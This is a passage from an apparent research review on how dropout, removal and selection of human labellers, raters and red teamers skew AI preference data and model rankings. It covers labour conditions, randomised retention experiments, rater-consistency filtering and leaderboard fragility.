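Forums can also make a problem look bigger than it is. In 2011 the team announced that it would add simulated images to test for bias, and volunteers responded with 28 blog comments and 130 forum posts. Some said they intended to stop. But the same person wrote the first response in both places, and several other critics referred to that person's arguments. An organiser would need activity records to find out how many of the volunteers who said they would stop actually did.

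*Best practice guidelines for citizen science in mental health research*, a systematic review, lists other reasons researchers have given for drop-out: busy schedules, technical problems, major life events, a preference for meeting in person and a lack of acknowledgement. Most of these have no obvious connection to how a person would judge an AI answer, but they could still cause selective attrition, for instance if parents of young children have less time and also judge answers about children's safety differently.

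### Pay and irregular work

Paid labellers may want to continue but be unable to afford to. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America union with the advocacy group TechEquity, combines a survey of 160 US data workers with 15 in-depth interviews. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities.

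Waiting for tasks reduces respondents' effective hourly pay. About two thirds waited at their computers for work at least three hours a week, and 26% waited more than eight. Only 30% received pay for time without tasks. A respondent with median pay and hours who also waited eight hours unpaid would earn $435 for a 37-hour week, or $11.76 an hour.

People with savings or a partner's salary can put up with irregular work for longer than people who depend on it for rent. A project with gaps between batches might therefore lose its poorer labellers first, even if everyone dislikes the gaps equally. Testing this would require income data on both the people who left and those who stayed.

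The union campaigns for better conditions, and workers with complaints may have been more willing to answer, so the percentages may be too high for US data workers as a whole. A survey that reached only satisfied workers who stayed would have the opposite error.

The respondents included people who rate Google's products. One of them, Kirn Gill II, described low-paid workers whom companies treat as "little more than employee ID numbers". Respondents also worried about the purpose of the work. Just over half (52%) believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. Better-paid professionals may have similar worries. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes the business of paying them to teach their jobs to AI models as both a bonanza and bleak.

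Some unhappy workers stay but stop doing the job properly. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed a contractor who had worked on models for several AI companies. The contractor either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one, and doubted this made much difference because hundreds of others were rating too.

The effect of one unreliable labeller on accuracy depends on how much of the data they supply. Suppose honest labellers choose the better answer 75% of the time. If someone who supplies 0.1% of the labels starts choosing at random, overall accuracy barely changes. If that person supplies 20%, accuracy falls to 70%, or to 65% if they reverse every choice. A retention curve would not show this drop, because it tracks only whether people keep contributing.

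### Layoffs and removals

In September 2025 xAI laid off at least 500 people who labelled data for its chatbot, Grok, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Data Annotators*, which cites Business Insider. The company cut generalist "AI tutors" and planned to make its specialist team ten times larger. Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* adds that staff learned of the cuts by email on a Friday evening. The company was still expanding the team in February, and added about 700 people in the months before the layoffs, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025).

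In an activity log, these 500 people would look like a sudden wave of drop-outs, even though they did not choose to leave. The change also affects whose judgments the company collects. A team of doctors and financial analysts should be better at catching errors in medicine and finance, but it may be less representative of the public on questions of taste or values.

Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reports that the data-labelling company Sama is winding down and liquidating its assets. Its workers will lose their jobs whether or not they liked them, so attrition within that pool will not be selective. But any client that relied on Sama would lose all those workers' perspectives at once.

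Other workers are removed because of their own conduct. Some of OpenAI's projects involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document Cox obtained. Contractors said their employers regularly dismissed people for using AI to do the work. Mercor, which employed two of them, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

These removals protect the data, since an AI-written judgment adds no human opinion, but they may also exclude honest people. Reviewers are not allowed to use AI-detection software, which the instructions describe as unreliable, and have to judge the overall pattern. Warning signs can include repetitive wording and very fast work, though experienced labellers may also work quickly.

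Removal and loss of interest can overlap. One contractor who lost the job for using AI told Cox they felt "no joy in the work". The employer's records would show this as screening, but the contractor had given up on the task before the employer acted.

The distinction matters to an organiser trying to keep people. Steadier work might retain labellers who can't afford to wait for tasks, and more interesting work might have helped the contractor who turned to AI. Neither would have kept the xAI generalists in their jobs, because their employer wanted different skills.

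### Psychological strain among red teamers

Red teamers have an additional reason to leave, because they spend their time trying to produce disturbing material. In a 2022 study at Anthropic, Ganguli and colleagues cited informal feedback and surveys in reporting that red team members enjoyed the work and had no significant negative emotions. However, the survey results they published cover a different task, reviewing attacks that others had made.

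Those results come from 49 anonymous responses from a pool of 15 reviewers, while 324 people had made the attacks. The reviewers were Upwork workers with whom the team had a closer relationship. Anthropic paid them at least $20 an hour, gave them daily support on Slack and let them skip transcripts they didn't want to read. The team at first sent the survey after every ten tasks, or 100 conversations, so a reviewer who quit early might never have received it.

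Reviewers who answered rated how they felt on a scale from 0 to 4. The averages were 0.31 for upset and 0.24 for afraid, which is good evidence that these reviewers felt little distress. The positive ratings were also modest, averaging 0.92 for inspired and 1.73 for attentive. The evidence of enjoyment comes mainly from written comments, such as one calling the tasks "so fun".

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, measured the feelings of 20 people before and after they spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots express prejudice against people like them. The participants had attended universities outside Seoul, which carry a stigma in South Korea. Distress and negative emotions rose sharply, with average increases about as large as the standard deviation of the individual changes. Positive emotions and individual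 self-esteem did not change significantly.

Five of the 20 participants had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart or feelings of shame. But 14 said 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed to stop, and only one asked to finish early. People can find red teaming upsetting and still want to continue, so low attrition is poor evidence that a team is coping well.

The study probably understates the strain in an unscreened group, because the researchers excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. It also covered only one session and had no comparison group doing a different task.

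Longer-term accounts are more troubling. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22. Only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did red teaming. Participants described intrusive thoughts, poor sleep and moral injury (lasting guilt or shame from acting against one's own values). One red teamer had studied white supremacist blogs to learn how their writers used language.

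Across all 67 people, average sleep quality was between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. But the interviews suggest that red teamers who were better at making a model produce harmful output could feel worse about themselves. If that drives them away, a project would lose the people most likely to find its remaining flaws. The study can't show whether this happens, because the researchers recruited people employed in this work, partly through their employers.

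Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, contrast Anthropic's positive result with accounts like these. They argue that red teaming has its own risks because people have to act as someone malicious, rather than only look at harmful content. Anthropic's red teamers could choose their own topics and avoid any that upset them, which may explain part of the difference, since people assigned a subject may not be able to do this.

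Direct evidence is still thin. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) noted that there was little empirical research on red teamers' mental health, and much of the argument since then has relied on studies of content moderators. In one of these, *I've Seen Enough* (2025), ongoing stress, negative beliefs and a habit of avoiding problems predicted post-traumatic stress and depression three months later. Researchers could follow red teamers in the same way, but they would need to keep contacting those who quit. Otherwise, if the most distressed people left, the average red teamer would appear to recover even if nobody felt better.

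## Randomised experiments on keeping contributors

People who respond to a reminder or a bonus may have been keener from the start, so comparing them with everyone else doesn't show what keeps people contributing. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the outset, and the Good Judgment Project used it to test training. Several researchers have run randomised experiments on Zooniverse, usually measuring how much work people did.

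### Recruitment emails

In October 2016 Zooniverse emailed 36,513 members of its mailing list about Gravity Spy, a new project in which volunteers sort the bursts of noise that disturb gravitational-wave detectors. It randomly assigned each member to receive one of four versions of the email. All four described the project identically but opened and closed with different appeals: to learn about astrophysics, to join fellow volunteers, to contribute to science, or to help astrophysicists.

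Lee, Crowston and colleagues (2017), in *Recruiting Messages Matter*, counted clicks on the link over three weeks. The click rate was lowest for the appeal to help scientists (4.70%) and highest for the appeal to learn (5.80%). Lee, Crowston and colleagues (2018), in *Appealing to different motivations in a message to recruit citizen scientists*, then followed the same people's work until the end of January 2017.

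| Appeal | Emails | Clicked | Contributed | Returned for another session | Classifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn about science | 9,123 | 529 | 194 | 70 | 38,140 |
| Join a community | 9,130 | 490 | 176 | 73 | 30,844 |
| Contribute to science | 9,129 | 508 | 215 | 97 | 63,151 |
| Help scientists | 9,131 | 429 | 223 | 98 | 53,321 |

The email asking people to help scientists drew the fewest clicks but produced the most contributors. By these counts, 52% of the people who clicked on it classified something, compared with 36% to 42% for the other appeals. But people chose whether to click, so random assignment doesn't guarantee that those who clicked on different emails were comparable. The appeal may have persuaded people to work, or discouraged those who were only curious from clicking.

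Comparing everyone who received an email avoids this problem. By this measure, 2.4% of people asked to help scientists contributed, compared with 1.9% of those invited to join a community, the lowest rate for any appeal. None of the differences between appeals passes the strict threshold that Lee and colleagues used to account for multiple comparisons.

The evidence on whether contributors stayed is weaker still. Depending on the appeal, between 36% and 45% of contributors came back for another session, but any return after a break of more than 30 minutes counted, even on the same day. The differences between appeals were not statistically significant, though with only about 200 contributors per appeal, the trial could easily have missed a real difference.

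The appeal to contribute to science brought in twice as many classifications as the appeal to join a community. To test whether this was chance, Lee and colleagues shuffled the volunteers into 1,000 random groups, and the science appeal's total was higher than those of 98% of the groups. But with four appeals, the best one would do that well by chance about 8% of the time. The science appeal's total also depended heavily on a few very active volunteers. The mean number of classifications per volunteer in that group was 294 and the median was 58, and the effective number of contributors was only about 26.

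Lee and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and Zooniverse does not collect demographic information. An organiser choosing between these emails would know roughly how much work each might bring in, but not whether the emails would attract different kinds of people.

Publicity can also bring in people who soon leave. *Season Spotter*, another online project, ran a campaign challenging the public to help classify more than 9,000 pairs of images. According to *Volunteer recruitment and retention in online citizen science projects using marketing strategies* (2017), engagement rose during the campaign, but people who took part on more than one day stayed for a shorter period than before. The study compared results over time and was not a randomised trial, so something other than the campaign may have contributed.

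### Telling volunteers they are first

Volunteers in Higgs Hunters look for unusual particle decays in images from the Large Hadron Collider. The project added a message telling them when they were the first to see an image. *Guess what! You're the First to See this Event* (2016) reports that new volunteers who saw the message annotated more images.

*Motivating Participation through Novelty Cues* (Jackson, 2019) reports a field experiment that was not randomised. Zooniverse could not yet assign volunteers to groups, so everyone who received a new image saw the novelty message. Jackson compared two weeks in early 2015, when messages were appearing, with days before and after. Volunteers averaged 46 classifications per session in the message period and 27 in the comparison period.

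Looking only at people who saw a message would exaggerate its effect, because anyone who works for longer is more likely to come across a new image. Jackson's adjustment works as follows:

1. In the message period, 63% of sessions included at least one message. The other 37% averaged 15.7 classifications.
2. Jackson assumed that the comparison period had the same mixture, with 37% of its sessions also averaging 15.7.
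3. For the overall average to be 27.3, the remaining 63% must have averaged about 34.
4. The sessions that did include a message averaged 65, so the estimated effect is about 30 extra classifications.

This accounts for session length but not for other differences between the two periods, such as news coverage or the supply of new images. The same method showed a gain of about 11 classifications per session in Asteroid Zoo, where the comparison was also not randomised.

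By May 2017 Zooniverse could assign people at random, and Jackson repeated the test in Gravity Spy. The 193 volunteers in the message group averaged 51 classifications per session, and the 229 in the control group averaged 55. After the adjustment, the message group was still slightly behind, but the difference was not significant. Jackson suggests that Gravity Spy's system of levels, which volunteers unlock as they progress, may have mattered more to them than novelty. Alternatively, the earlier gains may have come from differences between the periods. The randomised test is better evidence about the message's effect, although it covered only one project for 16 days.

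The results for retention are similar. In Higgs Hunters, 29% of people who saw a message in their first session returned, compared with 19% of those who didn't. In Gravity Spy the figures were 34% and 28%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These comparisons are again biased in favor of the message, because people who worked longer in their first session had more chances to see it and were probably more likely to return anyway.

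### Prompts before a predicted departure

A project can also try messaging volunteers just before they leave. Segal, Gal and colleagues (2016), in *Intervention Strategies for Increasing Engagement in Crowdsourcing*, built a system that predicts in real time when a volunteer is about to stop. In experiments on Galaxy Zoo, they varied the message and its timing relative to the predicted departure. Messages had a larger effect on contributions as the system gained more data about users, which suggests that better predictions made the messages more useful.

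Most new volunteers leave after one session, so the system has the least information about the people most likely to leave.

A badly timed prompt can also interrupt someone who would have carried on. In *Optimizing Interventions via Offline Policy Evaluation*, Segal, Gal and colleagues propose a method that weighs a message's long-term benefit against this risk. Suppose a prompt gains 10 classifications from each recipient who was about to leave and loses 2 from each who wasn't. If one recipient in ten was about to leave, ten prompts would gain 10 classifications and lose 18. Prompting would increase the total only if more than one recipient in six was about to leave.

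### Less work, done more accurately

Lyons and Zhang (2019), in *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort*, measured accuracy as well as volume. They invited 3,300 Zooniverse members to classify photographs of Kenyan rangeland and randomly assigned 1,100 to each of three versions of the project. One version had an added message that contributions would advance crowd science and machine learning. Another had a message that contributions would save the researchers' time and replace paid student assistants. The control version had neither message.

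Only 197 people took part, in similar numbers from each group. Their work differed much more.

| Version | Participants | Photographs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 61 | 35% |
| Advancing science and machine learning | 72 | 49% |
| Saving researchers' time | 64 | 45% |

A classification counted as correct only if every answer about the photograph was right. Both message groups were more accurate than the control group, but the difference was statistically significant only for the message about science (P = 0.03), not for the message about saving time (P = 0.155). The control group classified significantly more photographs per person than either message group, and more than twice as many as the group told about saving time. The groups spent about the same total time, and the number of accurate classifications per person did not differ significantly. An organiser who counted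 only classifications would have chosen the control version, although it produced the least accurate work.

Lyons and Zhang could not tell whether the messages attracted more careful people or made the same people more careful. A survey answered by between 39% and 48% of each group gave some evidence that the messages changed the mix of backgrounds and motives among contributors. The difference would matter when people label AI answers on contested questions, because attracting a different group could change the verdict, while making everyone more careful should do little harm.

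The trial cannot show how large such a change might be, because Lyons and Zhang scored accuracy only on questions with a clear answer. Different kinds of people would be most likely to disagree on the excluded questions.

Pay and recognition can likewise increase activity without improving quality as much. In a large experiment on Mechanical Turk, forecasters received daily feedback comparing their predictions with another forecaster's, as either a ranking or a payment. The feedback significantly increased their engagement. However, ordinary accuracy scoring alone and accuracy scoring combined with rankings tied for the best forecast quality.

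### When better retention narrows the pool

In the earlier invented pool of 1,000 sign-ups, average support for answer X was 52%, but X received only 48.1% of the labels. This happened because type B contributors liked X more than type A did, but only 20% of type B returned, compared with 40% of type A.

Suppose the organiser adds a leaderboard that appeals only to type A and doubles that group's return rate. Overall retention rises from 32% to 56%, and the project collects 64% more labels. But support for X falls to 44.9%, even further from its level among the people who signed up.

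If the organiser instead offers flexible hours, which double type B's return rate and leave type A's unchanged, retention rises only to 40%. But both types then return at the same rate, so support for X goes back to 52%. The leaderboard would do better in a trial that measured retention or output, even though flexible hours would produce a more representative judgment.

To detect this, the organiser could ask everyone the same few questions before assigning them to a scheme, then compare the initial answers of those who stay under each scheme. With 280 people staying under one scheme and 200 under the other, a difference would again have to be consistent across several questions to be convincing.

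### How drop-out can create a false effect

Attrition can also undermine experiments that don't study retention, such as the Good Judgment Project's work on teamwork. If different kinds of people leave each group, the groups may no longer be comparable.

Suppose researchers want to know whether writing a reason for each choice makes labellers stricter. They randomly assign 200 people to write reasons and 200 just to click. Half of each group is strict and rejects 60% of AI answers, while the other half is lenient and rejects 20%. Suppose also that writing reasons doesn't change anyone's judgment, so both groups would reject 40% of answers if everybody finished.

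| Group | Strict people who finish | Lenient people who finish | Answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click only | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 40% |
| Write reasons | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 50% |

The lenient people find the writing tedious, and 70 of them leave. The researchers see a 10-point difference and might wrongly conclude that explaining a choice makes people harsher. Recruiting ten times as many people would make the researchers more confident in this conclusion, because the same proportions would leave.

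Equal drop-out rates wouldn't guarantee a fair comparison either. If the click-only group had instead kept 30 strict people and 90 lenient ones, both groups would have lost 40% of their members. The click-only group would then reject 30% of answers, and the false effect would grow to 20 points.

The researchers can estimate how wrong they might be by filling in the missing answers with extreme values. In the table's version, 80 people are missing from the writing group and 20 from the click-only group. If the missing people could have rejected anything from none to all of the answers, the true effect of writing reasons could range from a 16-point decrease in rejection to a 34-point increase, so the finishers' 10-point difference doesn't establish whether writing reasons raises or lowers rejection.

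When the outcome is success at a task, researchers can also count people who leave as having failed. Suppose 100 people work with an AI system and 100 without it, and 50 in each group would succeed. If 30 of the people struggling without AI give up, 50 of the remaining 70 succeed, or 71%, and the AI appears to lower the success rate. Counting the 30 as failures brings the figure back to 50%, which is correct because they would have failed anyway. If they had left out of boredom and would otherwise have succeeded, counting them as failures would make the AI look more helpful than it is.

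### Attrition in a laboratory trial of AI

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in an eight-week trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed the three core tasks.

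The trial had 39 sessions of four hours each, and participants attended 37 on average. Everyone was offered the same terms, an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing, so the trial doesn't show how much the pay contributed to this high attendance.

Twelve people in the internet group (16%) and 13 in the AI group (17%) stopped early or attended too few sessions to count as having followed the full programme. At least two of those in the AI group withdrew within 48 hours without using the AI models. Average ages stayed the same after these exclusions, at 24.0 in the internet group and 23.1 in the AI group, but the people who left could still have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

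Hong and colleagues included all 153 people in their main analysis and counted the 25 as non-completers. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks, so the trial found no benefit from AI on its main outcome. With so few completions, it could have missed a substantial benefit. The models date from mid-2025, so the result is a poor guide to what the much stronger models of late 2026 could do.

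How the analysis treated attrition mattered more for cell culture, one of the core tasks.

| People included | AI group | Internet group | Difference | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned | 53 of 77 (69%) | 42 of 76 (55%) | 13.6 points | 0.059 |
| Those who followed the full programme | 51 of 64 (80%) | 40 of 64 (63%) | 17.2 points | 0.025 |

Excluding the 25 moved the result across the usual 5% significance threshold, even though the two groups had lost almost the same number of people and the losses don't appear to have favored either group. Subtracting one row from the other shows that two of the excluded people in each group had succeeded at cell culture. Most of those excluded from both groups had failed, so leaving them out raised both success rates and widened the gap.

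The result for everyone assigned is safer to rely on because it keeps the groups that random assignment created. It shows how many people succeed when given access to AI, including those who give up. The result for the smaller group is meant to show what AI does for people who persist, but that comparison is fair only if similar people persisted in both groups. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which is another reason not to rely on the 0.025.

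They handled attrition differently when they measured speed. The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, in an analysis that counted people only until they left. This method assumes that people who left would have succeeded at the same rate as those still working. If people mostly leave because they are struggling, the method overestimates how quickly a group would have succeeded, and the comparison is skewed if that happens more in one group.

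### Bonuses for careful labelling

Labelling companies could use pay to encourage care as well as persistence, but they first need a way to measure care on questions with no right answer. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose checking whether each labeller's answers are consistent with one another, rather than whether they match an expert's.

In the model, a labeller either considers a comparison carefully or chooses at random. Suppose someone with firm preferences is careful 80% of the time and sees some comparisons twice. Both answers will be careful for 64% of the repeated comparisons, and those answers will match. Half of the other 36% will match by chance, for an overall match rate of 82%. Someone who is careful 40% of the time would have a match rate of 58%.

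Like the hidden tests in Community Alignment, this check doesn't penalise unusual tastes. But a labeller who always picks the longer answer without reading would pass it every time, so an organiser would also need some tests with obvious answers.

Liu and colleagues then compare a fixed bonus for reaching a consistency target with pay that rises steadily with the measured score. The fixed bonus depends more on luck. If it requires 20 matches out of 25, the labeller with the 82% match rate will miss it about 29% of the time. Under the steady scheme, the same bad luck would cost the labeller only part of the bonus.

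For each scheme they calculate how far the company falls short of what it could achieve by observing care directly. With *n* checked comparisons, the shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n* under steadily rising pay and 1/√(*n* log *n*) under the fixed bonus. Increasing the checks from 100 to 400 would therefore cut the shortfall to about a quarter with rising pay, but only to a little under half with the fixed bonus. They also prove that no other kind of contract can make the shortfall shrink faster than 1/*n*.

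These results are mathematical, and Liu and colleagues illustrate them with real preference data. Finding out how labellers would respond to the two schemes calls for a randomised trial. For example, careful people who miss a fixed bonus through bad luck might quit, and a company that looked only at the consistency of those who remained would not notice the loss.

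## Reanalyses that remove, cap or reweight contributors

Screening out inconsistent labellers may change the verdict as well as reduce noise. In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful it would be for an AI system to answer various prompts, using a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed the dataset and reported that removing highly inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by more than 13 points, although their detailed results suggest a smaller effect.

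### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency in three steps:

1. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy. The team kept only the labels on which all three models agreed.
2. For each person who had rated at least five prompts on a theme, the team calculated how much that person's ratings varied within the theme.
3. It divided this variance by the variance of random sets of the same size, drawn from all of that person's ratings.

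Someone whose ratings have a variance of 300 within a theme and 600 across random sets gets a ratio of 0.5. The team treats a low ratio as a sign that the person has a stable view on the theme, and a ratio near 1 as a sign that they may not have one.

But a high ratio can also come from careful reading. One prompt about self-harm might ask how to support a friend, and another might ask for methods. Someone who rates the first 5 and the second 95 will look less consistent than someone who gives 90 to anything that mentions self-harm. People who treat a whole theme as dangerous may therefore score as more consistent, which could partly explain why the more consistent raters also gave higher harm ratings.

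The more consistent half of the pool rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. If both halves rated about the same number of prompts, removing the less consistent half would raise the pool's average by about 6.6 points, because that average lies midway between the two.

The team counted flipped verdicts by repeatedly drawing panels of five people and recording whether most of them rated a prompt above 50. Compared with panels from the whole pool, panels of more consistent people reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of less consistent people did so on 11. The published 18.6% may combine the two comparisons, since 28 flips would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If so, removing only the inconsistent half would flip about 11% of verdicts.

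A modest difference of opinion can change a small panel's verdict. If 45% of the whole pool and 55% of the consistent half consider a prompt harmful, a majority of a five-person panel will call it harmful 41% of the time when drawn from the whole pool and 59% when drawn from the consistent half. Two random halves of the pool would also disagree on some close prompts, so a fair test would compare the number of changed verdicts with the number that random halves produce.

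Some of the inconsistency is hard to explain as careful judgment. One person gave the same AI reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. When people rated pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

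Filtering is still a form of selection that gives half the pool no weight. By the covariance identity, it moves the average because consistency is related to strictness. Forecasters' past accuracy can justify giving some of them more weight, but no later outcome will show whether the stricter raters were right about harm. A rater can also misunderstand the question and still answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a strict threshold can exclude valid judgments, and that nobody has yet established whether such filtering improves a reward model.

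Demographic checks would probably miss this selection, because the team found that raters' demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency. An organiser could remove the less consistent half, see little change in the pool's mix of ages and ethnic groups, and wrongly conclude that the filter was neutral.

Consistency checks also favour people who stay. For a routine check, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Even at 8%, a person would have to label about 190 items to supply 15 repeats. The median labeller in Meta's Community Alignment dataset made 67 comparisons, which would yield only three to five repeats. An organiser who kept only people with enough repeats to show they were consistent would therefore exclude most brief contributors, however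 good their judgment.

### Choosing different raters

The PRISM dataset gives a more direct test of whether the choice of raters matters. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries about their backgrounds and how they wanted AI to behave, then asked each person to hold six conversations with AI models and score the replies.

The dataset has 8,011 conversations; it would have had 9,000 if everyone had followed the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues could test 1,396 participants for inconsistent ratings, so at least 93% of those surveyed must have gone on to the conversations. That is a small loss by the standards of volunteer projects, and these participants were paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Cyberattacks, rather than a lack of interest, interrupted some participants' work.

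The analysis then excluded more people because the team needed equal numbers of three kinds of conversation from each person to compare models fairly. This left 1,246 participants (83%). The other 254 may have misread the instructions, lost count or had technical problems. They would look like drop-outs in a published ranking, although many had done most of the work.

Rankings of the 21 AI models depended heavily on who did the rating. When the team repeatedly drew random samples of 100 people and scored the models by how strongly each sample preferred them, the scores were noisy, and preference was spread fairly evenly among the top ten models. The rankings also seemed to vary by region. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell four places among US participants, another fell seven places in Asia, and a third rose seven places in Africa.

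The regional differences are weaker evidence than they look. The team recruited 88 people in South Africa, the only African country with eligible workers on the recruitment platform, so the African ranking is based on about that many people. Even random samples of 100 gave noisy scores, so much of the seven-place rise could be due to chance.

A second test measured what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone:

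1. Draw a group from the US sample and find the model that its members rate highest on average.
2. Assign that model to a wider population, such as the whole US sample or everyone in it who isn't white.
3. Calculate how highly that population rates the model and how often its members would choose it.
4. Repeat this with random groups of 10 to 100 people, and with groups of 100 who are all men, all white or all aged 45 or over.

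Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that suited other people poorly. Groups of 100 men chose worse models for the US sample as a whole than representative groups of 100 did. Groups of 100 white people appeared to choose slightly better models for the whole sample than representative groups did, but worse ones for people who were not white, so checking only average satisfaction would not have revealed the problem.

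When participants saw replies from several models, the most popular model was their favourite only 45% of the time. Keeping every contributor would make the choice of a single model more representative, but most people would still prefer a different one.

These tests imitate drop-out by drawing different groups from people who took part. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied people who actually returned, recruiting 530 of the 1,500 original participants (35%) two years later. The new data are linked to the old, so researchers can compare the 2023 ratings of these 530 people with those of the other 970. A consistent difference would show that the people in the follow-up had different tastes from the start, whether the others declined, could not be reached or were never invited.

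### Dropping a few votes

Removing far fewer people than that can change which model leads a leaderboard. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would reorder a ranking. Out of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two swapped the top two models, and removing three changed which models were in the top five.

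The method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models' scores, removes the votes that contribute most, and recalculates the whole ranking to check whether the models' order reverses. It can miss a fragile ranking, but it reports a reversal only if one occurs in the recalculated scores.

When two models are ranked closely, removing a few votes can change which one leads. Suppose two models face only each other, and one leads by 501 votes to 499. Removing three of the leader's votes reverses the order. If the lead were 550 to 450, reversing the order would require removing 101 of the leader's votes.

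Surprising results also have more influence than expected ones. When scores are fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula, each vote pulls on a model's score in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted probability. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down nine times as hard as a win pulls it up. The two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena were both upsets, in which GPT-4-1106-preview lost to much weaker models ranked 43rd and 45th.

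Huang and colleagues removed the most damaging votes they could find, so their result is a worst case. Losing two random votes would almost certainly change nothing. They also removed individual votes, whereas losing a contributor removes all of that person's votes, some of which may cancel out. The result shows that a couple of unusual visitors could decide first place, but not how often ordinary turnover does.

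| Ranking | Judge | Removals that change first place | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The basketball figure suggests that fragility comes from close competition and isn't specific to online voters. Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't remove the fragility. MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions, was much more robust, and Huang and colleagues credit its expert judges and better questions. But it compared only six models, so wide gaps between them may also have helped.

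When two nearly equal models swap ranks, it makes little difference to someone choosing which to use, though it may matter a great deal to a company that wants to advertise first place. Changing more of the votes can move models further. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

### Caps, equal votes and demographic weights

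Organisers have several ways to limit the influence of the most active people or make up for those who are missing.

| Method | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Per-person cap | Each account belongs to one person, and light contributors resemble the people who left | Labels above the cap, or most of their weight |
| One person, one vote | Those who contributed at least once represent everyone who should count | More influence for hasty first attempts |
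| Demographic weighting | Within each group, those who stayed judge like those who left | Personal data, and a less precise average |
| Models of individual annotators | Each person has stable tastes and has left enough data to learn them | Identifiers, more data per person and a choice about whose model to use |

The first two give different results in the earlier pool of 1,000 sign-ups. Support for answer X was 52% among everyone who signed up and 48.1% in the pooled labels. If the organiser keeps at most 20 labels from each person, support rises to 49.8%, so Y still wins narrowly. The effective number of contributors rises from 195 to 331, although the organiser discards 72% of the labels. Giving each contributor one vote restores support to 52% and raises the effective number to 500.

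A cap may discard the only labels on some questions. An organiser can instead keep every label and give less weight to those from prolific contributors, so that someone with 100 labels has the same total influence as someone with 20. Both methods need reliable identities, because an anonymous voter could get around the limit by opening a second account.

Giving each person an equal vote works less well when brief contributors are careless, because someone who clicked once without reading counts as much as someone who thoughtfully compared a hundred answers. The effect also depends on the question. In 44 cases where PRISM participants had given identical replies very different scores, Ghafouri and colleagues found an average difference of 35.0 points when every case counted equally and 33.2 when every person did. The most active raters had barely affected that result, but a set this small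 and unusual can't show how equal votes would change a verdict about AI answers.

Kirk and colleagues had difficulty matching PRISM's US sample to census demographics. They selected people by combinations of age, sex and ethnicity, which reduced the sample from 297 to 230, and some groups were too small to match. A census-matched sample of 300 would include 0.83 Black women aged 18 to 24, and the US sample had no Asian women aged 45 to 54. The researchers point out that a smaller sample may be less representative on characteristics that nobody measured.

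Weighting the original 297 people would have kept all of them, but it could not have supplied the views of the missing women. It also would not correct differences of opinion within a group, as the earlier example of weighting by age showed.

### Models of individual annotators

Another approach is to learn how each person judges before deciding how to combine the judgments. Work on this approach began with a warning that models trained on data from a few prolific people can learn those people's habits as well as the task. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), by Geva and colleagues, tested for this in language-understanding datasets written by crowd workers, including MNLI and CommonsenseQA, and found that models often did worse on examples from workers who had contributed nothing to the training data.

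A test set written by the same workers would hide this weakness, because the model could score well by recognising their habits. Researchers usually guard against this by having different people write the training and test sets. The same applies to reward models. If the same 20 labellers supply both the training and test choices, a high score is little evidence of how well the model predicts anyone else's choices.

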